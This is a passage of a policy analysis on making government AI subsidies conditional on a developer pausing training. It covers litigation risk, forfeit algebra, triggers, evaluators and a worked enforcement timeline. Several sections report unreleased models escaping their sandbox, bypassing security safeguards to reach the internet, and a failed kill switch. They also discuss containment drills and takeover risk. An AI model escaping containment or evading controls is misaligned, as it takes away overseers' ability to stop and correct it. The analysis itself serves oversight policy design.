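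A developer would argue that its models are speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and companies have begun to claim the same for chatbot output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if a higher court disagreed, an order to stop a training run would be easier to defend than a ban on releasing a finished model, because nobody outside the company has yet read the unfinished model's output. A condition requiring the developer to declare publicly that its model was dangerous would be the hardest to defend, because it would resemble the pledge that the Court struck down.

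The 2013 decision creates a problem for drafting a pause condition. In earlier cases, the Court had been more willing to accept a limit on a recipient's speech if the recipient could still speak through a separate affiliate. But a pause condition has to cover affiliates, because otherwise a recipient could evade it by training through one. If a court were to decide that training was speech, the clause covering affiliates would be the one most likely to fail.

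#### Adding a pause to an existing award

The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must clearly state its conditions on grants to states and cannot surprise them with new ones after they have accepted the money. Contract law also protects private companies. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with savings banks after Congress changed the banking rules.

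Congress could still pass a law requiring all developers to pause, and a contract would not normally exempt a company from it. It would be harder to make a single recipient forfeit money already awarded under a condition added later. Agencies have also had trouble adding conditions to new payments. In *King County v. Turner*, a federal judge in Seattle in 2025 blocked several departments from attaching immigration and diversity terms to local governments' grants, after finding that Congress had probably not authorised those terms.

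A recipient is more likely to agree to a new condition when it wants something more from the agency, such as a larger award, a later deadline or another phase of a lease. The Commerce Department had that advantage while Intel was waiting for the rest of its grant.

#### Where a developer would have to sue

The Trump administration ended thousands of grants in 2025, and the resulting lawsuits changed what recipients can expect from the courts. In *Department of Education v. California*, decided that April, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government stop paying teacher-training grants while the case continued. The Court concluded that the claim was probably for money under a contract. Such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to keep a programme going.

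In August 2025, the Supreme Court drew a finer distinction in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a dispute over about $783 million in research grants. Researchers had to challenge the grant cancellations in the Court of Federal Claims, but a federal district court could still hear challenges to the policy behind them. Justice Barrett's vote decided both questions, since four justices would have left both kinds of challenge in the district courts and four would have removed both.

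Constitutional claims have stayed in the ordinary courts in at least some cases. In September 2025, a judge in Boston ruled for Harvard on its claim that the government had cut its research money in retaliation for protected speech, but held that some of its other claims belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Lower courts still disagreed in 2026 about which claims belong in which court.

These decisions would help an agency that stopped paying a developer that refused to pause. The developer could sue for the money, but it would probably struggle to get a quick order restoring it. It might do better to challenge the pause policy itself or claim a violation of free speech. The law is less settled for computing power, because a developer that wanted its chips back would be seeking a remedy that the Court of Federal Claims cannot usually order.

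The same rules also make it riskier for a developer to rely on public support. If an agency ended its funding for political reasons, the developer might wait years for compensation.

The decisions limit only claims brought against the United States. An agency with a contractual right to specific performance could still seek it in federal district court, while the developer's claim for lost money would go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington.

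## How large the forfeit must be

Even if a pause condition survived every lawsuit, developers might refuse to sign it, or might sign it and keep training anyway. The government would need a subsidy large enough to persuade a developer to sign and a forfeit large enough to make it stop training. In most plausible cases the forfeit has to be many times the subsidy, so a clawback, which takes back only what the government gave, would be too small.

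### The acceptance and deterrence conditions

A developer that intends to keep its promise will accept the support if

S ≥ p × C

It will obey when the trigger occurs if

q × k × F + R ≥ G

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Subsidy | To be calculated |
| p | Chance, at signing, that the trigger will occur | 20% |
| C | Cost of pausing, as the developer estimates it at signing | $20 billion |
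| q | Chance that the government detects a breach | 90% |
| k | Chance that the government collects the forfeit after detecting a breach | 30% |
| F | Forfeit | To be calculated |
| R | Other losses from a breach, such as damage to reputation | Zero |
| G | Gain from carrying on instead of pausing | $20 billion |

Both conditions assume that the developer cares only about its average financial result, so a 10% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. The values are invented, but they give a sense of scale:

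S ≥ 0.2 × $20 billion = $4 billion

F ≥ $20 billion ÷ (0.9 × 0.3) ≈ $74 billion

At signing, the developer sees an 80% chance that it will never have to pause, so it asks for a subsidy of only a fifth of the $20 billion that pausing would cost. When the trigger occurs, it faces the full cost, so the forfeit must be five times the subsidy even with perfect enforcement. Imperfect enforcement raises the necessary forfeit to about 18.5 times the subsidy, because a developer that disobeys loses on average only 27 cents for each dollar of forfeit.

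If the government ignored this and demanded only its $4 billion back after a breach, carrying on would cost the developer $1.08 billion on average and gain it $20 billion. The trigger has just a 20% chance of occurring, so a developer that planned from the start to disobey would expect to lose only $216 million of its subsidy. It would sign for almost any sum, so the government could not treat a signature as evidence that the developer would stop.

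### What would bring the forfeit down

The result depends heavily on collection, on the losses a developer would suffer anyway, and on what its rivals do.

| Change from the example | Subsidy needed | Forfeit needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $74 billion |
| Certain collection | $4 billion | $22 billion |
| Certain detection and collection | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Other losses of $10 billion | $4 billion | $37 billion |
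| Other losses of $10 billion and certain collection | $4 billion | $11 billion |
| Rivals pause too, cutting the cost and the gain to $5 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |
| Gain turns out to be $40 billion when the trigger occurs | $4 billion | $148 billion |

Making collection certain would help far more than improving detection, because in the example the government already catches nine breaches in ten. The 30% chance of collection is a guess, but the record of American states gives little reason for a much higher one.

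Other losses could be large if customers, staff or the government turned against a developer that broke its word. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation. After the dispute over military use, the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. But for a $4 billion clawback to be enough in the example, these other losses would have to reach $18.9 billion, and the clawback would supply only about 5% of the deterrence. Some investors might also welcome a refusal to pause.

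If rivals also pause, a developer gains less by carrying on, so the forfeit can be smaller. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's argument that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. If a common rule cut the gain from carrying on to $5 billion, the government would need only a quarter of the original forfeit.

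#### A forfeit bigger than the subsidy

The algebra doesn't require the forfeit to equal the subsidy. A government could pay $4 billion and demand $74 billion after a breach. Intel's CHIPS agreement instead capped the company's liability.

American courts usually refuse to enforce a contract term that sets damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. An agency could defend a large forfeit by arguing that a dangerous model might do enormous harm, but courts would be more likely to enforce a penalty that Congress had set in a statute.

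A large forfeit costs a compliant developer nothing if the government never makes mistakes. But if there were a 1% chance that the government would wrongly find a breach and collect $74 billion, the developer would want another $740 million before signing. A vague trigger would make such mistakes more likely, so it would make the subsidy more expensive and the pause harder to enforce.

The developer could instead deposit $22 billion of its own money with a third party, which would hand it to the government after a proven breach. The government would then be almost certain to collect. If the deposit earned two percentage points less than the developer could make elsewhere, it would cost the developer about $440 million a year, which the subsidy would also have to cover. The risk of losing the deposit would provide nearly all the deterrence, and the subsidy would mainly be an incentive to sign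 the agreement.

### The forfeit beside a developer's finances

Intel's $7.865 billion award is one of the largest under the CHIPS programme. If the chances of detection and collection are the same as in the example, the threat of losing that much would deter a developer only from a breach worth less than $2.1 billion.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). An award the size of Intel's would be about a tenth of the money raised and less than 0.5% of the company's value. The $74 billion forfeit would be about 4% of its value. Anthropic could probably have paid that even before the sale, since it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading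 of the company's prospectus. A government could not collect such a sum from a small developer.

#### What 60 to 90 days might cost

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a pause could cost. Its run rate (the yearly revenue implied by recent usage and subscriptions) was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, as Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, reported. If every sale stopped, the loss of revenue would be

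60 days: $81 billion × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ $13 billion

90 days: $81 billion × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $20 billion

The run rate can overstate revenue, because Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13. Revenue for the September quarter was $16.956 billion. At that rate, the loss would be about $11 billion over 60 days and $17 billion over 90.

But few proposed pauses would stop every sale. A developer that delayed its next model could keep selling its current ones and would mostly lose growth. Anthropic's run rate was about $47 billion in late May, according to R&D World, so it rose by nearly $7 billion a month from then until the end of October. If a 90-day delay stopped that growth completely and growth then resumed at the old pace, the run rate would be $21 billion lower than without the delay, and Anthropic would lose about $18 billion of revenue over the first year. A 60-day delay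 would cost about $13 billion. If only half the growth depended on new models, the losses would be half as large.

A company that loses sales usually loses less profit than revenue, because its costs fall too. Anthropic's costs would fall less than usual, because it would have to pay for much of its computing power whether or not it had a new model to sell. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

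The example's $20 billion is therefore a fair guess for a 90-day delay, perhaps a high one, if customers come back afterwards. It leaves out any lasting advantage that rivals might gain. If a pause led investors to value Anthropic just 1% lower, that alone would cost its shareholders $17.5 billion.

The government has already stopped sales once, for a shorter time. On 12 June 2026 it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% from the June quarter to the September quarter. This is weak evidence that longer pauses would cost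 little, since the stoppage lasted only 19 days and older models stayed on sale. The stoppage also shows that an agency with the right legal power can stop a product within hours without having subsidised the company that sells it.

#### A wait that costs research instead of sales

The 60 to 90 days come from Amodei, who proposes that a developer wait that long before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. The developer could sell the model in the meantime, so the wait would hurt it mainly by slowing its research.

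Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of a waiting period with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was modest because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Four months is still a long time for a company that waits alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

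With no payment and no common rule, Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors, while Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that he might extend.

The gain from carrying on could far exceed $20 billion if a developer believes that research speed will decide who survives. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If a pause created a 10% chance of losing the whole $1.75 trillion, the gain from carrying on would be $175 billion. The forfeit in the example would then have to be about $650 billion, which is far more than any plausible subsidy.

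On the other hand, a developer may value safety for its own sake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its founders together hold 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first long stage of building a model, from November to January with no forfeit at stake. Founders who believed a model was dangerous might stop for a much smaller forfeit than the algebra implies. The condition matters most when they don't believe the model is dangerous, or when the developer's leaders care less about safety.

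### When a fine becomes a price

Too small a forfeit may be worse than none. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes came late and forced a teacher to stay behind. They counted late arrivals for four weeks. Then six centres began fining parents 10 shekels per child for delays of more than ten minutes, while the other four changed nothing. The fine was less than 1% of the usual monthly fee.

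At the day-care centres that fined parents for late pick-ups, lateness rose until it had almost doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had once treated the teacher's patience as a favour they should not abuse, and came to see extra time as a service they could buy. They also suggest that parents had not known how the centre would punish repeated lateness, and inferred from the fine of 10 shekels that nothing worse would happen.

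A pause condition could have the same effect. Suppose a developer expected to lose $10 billion through angry staff, customers and officials if it ignored a trigger. A $4 billion clawback would add about $1.1 billion to that on average. But if people came to think that the developer had paid what it owed, and those other losses fell to $8 billion, the total would drop from $10 billion to $9.1 billion, making a breach more attractive than it was without the clawback. The Haifa result also suggests that repealing the clawback might not restore the old sense of obligation.

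Parents in the experiment faced only a tiny charge, and a very large one would presumably have brought them on time, so the experiment does not show that fines generally fail. A French city later fined late parents and did not see the increase in lateness that the Haifa centres had. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, it explained the burden on staff, and it could exclude a child as a last resort.

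A company board also differs from a parent running late, because it will probably weigh the financial consequences whether or not a contract mentions money. The safest lesson for drafting is that repayment should never be the only consequence. If the duty to pause continues after repayment and a court can still order the developer to stop, the developer cannot treat the forfeit as a fee.

### Paying later, or paying for the pause itself

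Money that a developer has already spent is hard to recover, so unpaid instalments should deter it more. Suppose half of the $4 billion is still unpaid when the trigger occurs, and the government can withhold that half as soon as it detects a breach. The developer's average loss is then

0.9 × $2 billion + 0.9 × 0.3 × $2 billion = $2.34 billion

This is more than twice the $1.08 billion it would lose if it already had all the money, but about an eighth of what the example requires. Better payment timing therefore cannot make up for a subsidy that is too small. The protection also shrinks with every payment, so it is weakest near the end of the contract, when a developer's models are likely to be most capable.

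A government could do much better by withholding the money until a pause happens. It might promise $22.2 billion, payable only after inspectors confirmed that the developer had stopped for the agreed time. A developer that secretly carried on would have a 90% chance of losing the payment, an expected loss of about $20 billion, which matches its gain from carrying on. Because the trigger has only a 20% chance of occurring, the expected cost to the government is $4.4 billion, barely more than the subsidy that secured only the developer's acceptance.

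This looks more like insurance than a clawback, and a developer whose model was selling badly might set off the trigger deliberately to collect the payment. Congress would have to set aside $22 billion for an event that may never occur, and voters might object to rewarding a company for building something dangerous. The payment would also have to grow with the developer's gain, because the promised amount would no longer be enough if that gain doubled to $40 billion.

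### Which developers would accept

Developers know better than the government how likely they are to reach the trigger, and those that expect never to pause have the least reason to refuse the offer. If a pause would cost $20 billion, a developer that sees a 5% chance of having to pause will sign for $1 billion, but one that sees a 40% chance will want $8 billion. A $4 billion offer would therefore attract only the first developer, though the government has more reason to worry about the second.

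Each pause costs the government more when only the developers least likely to reach the trigger accept the subsidy. Suppose developers' chances of reaching it are spread evenly between zero and 50%. Those below 20% accept the $4 billion, and their average chance is 10%. The government therefore spends $40 billion per expected pause, twice what it would spend if every developer had a 20% chance. The cost per pause is even higher if some developers sign but plan to disobey.

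The CHIPS programme had a milder version of this problem. Its limits on expansion in China affected few recipients, so most gave up little by accepting them. But Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC, which had the most to give up there, also signed, because they wanted American factories and the grants were large enough to matter.

A low chance of reaching the trigger can be a good sign. If the trigger is a dangerous capability without matching safeguards, a developer can lower its chance by building the safeguards early. The government would want to subsidise such a developer, and the condition would have done some good even without a pause. The government would find it hard to tell this developer from one that was merely behind its rivals, but it could ask for evidence of the safeguards before paying.

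Raising the subsidy would bring in riskier developers but also overpay the safe ones. Making the condition compulsory would avoid this selection problem, and the subsidy would then only be compensation.

### Whether conditions drive applicants away

Critics of the CHIPS programme argued that it asked too much of companies. In 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein complained that the government was adding goals, such as childcare, that would make factories slower and more expensive to build.

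Demand for the money was still strong. In February 2024, well after Congress had published the China conditions, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department had received more than 600 statements of interest. Makers of the most advanced chips alone had asked for more than $70 billion, while Commerce planned to spend about $28 billion on such projects. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, called some of the programme's terms unacceptable in 2023, but TSMC later signed.

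These figures show that Commerce had plenty of applicants despite the conditions, but they don't include companies that never applied. The amounts requested also overstate demand, because an applicant that expects a cut has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

The complaint about speed is stronger. More than two years passed between the signing of the Act and most of the first awards. Commerce had to examine each company's finances and plans, so the China conditions can explain only part of the delay. A slow negotiation is tolerable for a chip factory, which takes years to build. An AI developer might release several generations of models during the negotiation, and the baseline and trigger would then be out of date before anyone signed.

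AI developers can also do without a subsidy more easily than chipmakers could. Samsung's award covered almost 13% of its planned investment in Texas. A $4 billion subsidy would be less than 0.5% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, and few developers would let a government stop their main product in return for that.

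## How a pause condition would be written and checked

Suppose a developer wants public support enough to accept a duty to pause. The developer and the government would have to agree on when it must stop, what work must stop, who decides, and what it loses if it carries on. The table gives an illustrative condition adapted from the CHIPS guardrails, with invented deadlines.

| Part | Draft pause condition | Compared with the CHIPS guardrails |
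|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model fails a capability test without matching safeguards, or escapes the developer's control | Changed: CHIPS counts added factory capacity |
| Who declares it | An independent evaluator, though the developer must stop sooner if it learns first | Changed: the Commerce Secretary decides |
| What must stop | Work to make models more capable, on public and private chips | Copied: the Expansion Clawback also covers a recipient's own money |
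| Baseline | Test results, training compute and chip count on the day of signing | Copied: each agreement records a plant's capacity |
| Affiliates and suppliers | All companies under common control, and cloud suppliers through their contracts | Copied for affiliates, new for suppliers |
| Notice | 30 days before any large training run, plus a monthly certificate from the chief executive | Copied, but with regular certificates |
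| Deadlines | Stop within 24 hours, first decision in 14 days, appeal decided in another 14 | Changed: a CHIPS case can take 209 days, and the company may keep building |
| Forfeit | Immediate loss of public compute, then repayment with interest from the breach | Changed: CHIPS interest runs from the final notice |
| Amendment and waiver | Only with the evaluator's published consent, and never during a case | Changed: Commerce and the recipient can agree privately |
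| End of the pause | The evaluator accepts the developer's safety evidence or withdraws the trigger | New |

In late 2026, researchers and developers published several proposals for what they call pacing, or slowing AI development. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) mentions legislation and voluntary commitments as ways to impose a limit. A funding condition would be a third way, and it could use many of the paper's definitions.

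### What a cap on computing power would miss

To enforce a cap on the computing power used in one training run, an outsider needs to know how many chips the developer used and for how long. If an H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of them need about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100,000) ≈ 29 days

A cap at that level would have missed much of Anthropic's progress in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that the strongest models may have used more,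 since Kaplan wrote only "most". That is a fair reading, but a cap that caught only the strongest models would still let a developer build models nearly as strong without any check.

A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive every year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations when the developer signed would need only 10²⁶ two years later, and the developer could train it without reaching the cap.

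### Limits based on what a model can do

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the developer uses reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who says loss is much better than computing power alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

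But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would have allowed o3 too. Lorica also relays Anthropic's worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

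Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text worse than its abilities would suggest. They still think a loss limit would do some good, but less than other proposals would. Pachocki acknowledged that loss is hard to compare between companies.

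Capability tests measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers compare the two groups' success rates.

As Anthropic found, such trials are slow and can be inconclusive. Suppose 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The model might have made no difference, or it might have more than tripled the success rate. Reducing the margin of error to ±10 points would take about 154 people in each group.

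| Possible trigger | What an outsider needs to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip counts and usage records | Misses better algorithms |
| Pretraining loss | The model and an agreed set of unseen text | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Capability test | The model, testers and time | Slow and often inconclusive |
| Loss of control | Security logs | Comes after something has gone wrong |

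The draft uses computing power only to decide which runs the evaluator must test. If a run passes 10²⁶ operations, the developer must hand over a copy of the partly trained model. A high count alone would not stop the run, so the government could set the threshold low without halting harmless work. It could also include a schedule in the agreement for lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. If they improved sixfold a year, the threshold would fall from 10²⁶ to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after twelve months. Without a schedule, the government would need the developer's consent for every reduction.

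OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, suggests a way to deal with inconclusive tests. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a pause condition adopted this rule, an inconclusive test would mean a pause, because the developer would have to show that continuing was safe instead of the government having to prove that it was dangerous.

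This would make the condition much easier to enforce, but it would also cause more pauses, so developers would want more money before signing. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, so a contract that demanded one immediately might amount to a ban.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times partly because of an incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level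 for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

The other pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

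An escape is a good trigger in one respect, because investigators can establish from logs whether a model reached the internet, which is much less a matter of opinion than whether it would help a terrorist. But waiting for an escape is a poor way to find out that a model is dangerous, and the developer will usually know about the escape before the evaluator does. The draft therefore includes both escapes and capability tests, and requires the developer to stop without waiting for the evaluator.

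OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a newer system that runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central control that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A 24-hour deadline is therefore generous for a developer with similar controls. Because the earlier kill switch failed when OpenAI needed it, a government should require a successful drill before it releases any support, and repeat the drill without warning.

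### Who declares the trigger

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He criticizes Amodei's September call for a slowdown and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Amodei's November outline gives outsiders a larger part. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

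- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
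- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and he thinks companies can build AI safely. But the fifth principle would require a developer that reached one of his capability thresholds to stop training until its safeguards caught up. This is a pause obligation for that developer, and it is close to the trigger in the draft.

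The outline had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The worry is that a leading company will help write rules that suit it and burden its competitors. Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a small company can. But the outline exempts companies far from the frontier, and the waiting period would hurt the leaders most, so the charge doesn't fit these proposals well.

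A recipient could meet a funding condition more easily if it chose its own evaluator or negotiated its own test. The government should therefore appoint and pay the evaluator and apply the same thresholds to every recipient. An evaluator with no stake in the developer's success would also avoid some of the pressure that led Ohio to settle with General Motors.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. If he is right, a condition on American subsidies could at best provide a little more time.

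Häggström (2026) criticises Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Amodei argues that a company that follows AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Any pause agreement should include the same rule, because a developer would have less reason to look for dangers that an evaluator had missed if the evaluator's approval protected it from lawsuits.

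### What has to stop

The word "training" is too narrow to cover the work a pause should stop. A developer could halt its main training run and still use the same chips to test new methods on smaller models or give an existing model more reinforcement learning.

Westover and Sheffield try to define "capabilities activities" so that companies cannot easily escape the definition by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. They prefer a narrower definition than the simplest one, which would cover everything an AI company does, so that companies can use their remaining chips for safety research and outsiders can keep using the models and learning what they can do.

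The weak point of these conditions is that they don't cover small experiments. If a small experiment leads to a much more efficient training method, a developer could come out of a pause ready to advance faster than before. But a rule against small experiments would be almost impossible to check, so a government may have to accept this risk.

A less drastic option is to limit the share of a developer's chips that it uses for capabilities work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% of the chips serve customers. A developer with 200,000 chips would cut its capabilities work from 132,000 chips to 40,000 and earn money from the 102,000 serving customers. This would cost it far less than leaving the chips idle, provided that enough customers wanted the extra capacity. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate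 that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over.

A permanent share limit might suit a government that wanted to slow everyone's progress. When a trigger signals immediate danger, the draft requires the developer to stop all capabilities work but lets it reassign its chips to serving customers and safety research.

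#### Sister companies and rented chips

The Department of Commerce exempted research that a CHIPS recipient conducts entirely with its own related companies, because it was concerned about technology reaching foreign partners. A pause condition needs to cover related companies, or a developer could hand its partly trained model to a sister company.

Chipmakers run their own factories, but AI developers rent many of the chips they use, so a pause condition needs a new clause covering cloud suppliers. Under the draft, a developer could rent only from suppliers that agreed to give the evaluator usage records and to cut off a run on the evaluator's order. A supplier would lose revenue by cutting off a large customer, so it should owe damages if it ignored the order.

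#### The baseline and the certificate

Like a chipmaker, a developer would want to negotiate a high baseline. It might ask the government to record the results of an unreleased model, so that its next model would look like a smaller advance. The evaluator should therefore run the tests itself before the agreement is signed. The baseline would be used to identify a significantly stronger model, but it should not exempt a dangerous model from the pause. If the developer's existing model already failed the test, the developer would have to pause immediately.

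The monthly certificate closes the gap that the CHIPS rules leave for executives who report nothing. The chief executive would have to certify in writing that the company and its affiliates had started no large run without notice, so an executive who hid one would have to sign a false statement.

### One developer, with compute and with cash

Suppose a developer signs the agreement on 1 March 2027. It uses 200,000 H100 chips, 20,000 of which the government lends it for four years. At the IFP's figures of $11,250 per chip per year plus $560 for electricity, the loan is worth about $236 million a year, or $945 million in all. In the cash version, the government pays the developer $945 million at signing and the developer rents the same number of chips privately.

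The developer gives notice on 2 August and begins training on 1 September. The run uses 100,000 chips, including the 20,000 that the government supplied or paid for, and should take 90 days. It passes 10²⁶ operations on 29 September. The evaluator tests the partly trained model and finds a dangerous capability without matching safeguards. It declares the trigger met on 1 October, but the developer refuses to stop.

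| Date | Public compute | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2027 | The government cuts off 20,000 chips | The evaluator opens a case |
| 29 October | The appeal ends | The appeal ends and the debt falls due |
| 29 November | 15 days of training remain | Training ends |
| 14 December | Training ends | The government may still be trying to collect |

A run with 60 days left on all its chips would take 75 days on 80% of them, so withdrawal delays the model by 15 days. The developer can avoid the delay by moving 20,000 chips from other work to the run.

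The delay grows quickly with the public share of the run. If that share is s and T days remain, the delay is T × s ÷ (1 − s), assuming the developer cannot replace the withdrawn chips and the run's speed is proportional to the number of chips it uses.

| Share of the run on public chips | Delay with 60 days left |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 days |
| 20% | 15 days |
| 50% | 60 days |
| 90% | 540 days |

Withdrawal could therefore stop a developer like Sarvam in India but would barely inconvenience a large American one.

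Repayment applies more widely, because the developer owes the same sum whether it trains on public or private chips. But under the CHIPS timetable, the case could last until 27 April 2028, 150 days after training ended. Even under the draft's faster timetable, a repayment demand on 29 October would not stop the training, and the government would need a court order to do that.

Withdrawing the compute loan is a stronger financial penalty than clawing back the cash. The developer has used only seven months of the loan by 1 October, so withdrawal would almost certainly cost the developer the remaining value, about $806 million. If the government has a 30% chance of collecting the cash, as in the earlier deterrence example, the developer loses $283 million on average. Neither loss would deter a developer that expected to gain $20 billion by continuing.

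Cutting off the chips also makes the developer's training harder to monitor. While the developer trains on a government machine, the operator can see which jobs are running and how many chips they use. The government can no longer see this once the work moves to private data centres. It would be better to let the developer keep the public chips for safety research if it stops its private training too.

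Suppose instead that the developer obeys, and the appeal shows on 29 October that the evaluator was wrong. The developer has lost 28 days. If all 100,000 chips sat idle, the cost in chips and electricity would be

100,000 × $11,810 × 28 ÷ 365 ≈ $91 million

The government could promise to pay this cost if a pause is triggered by mistake. That would be a cheap way to make pausing first and disputing the trigger later acceptable, although it would not cover sales the developer lost to a faster rival.

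### Detecting a hidden training run

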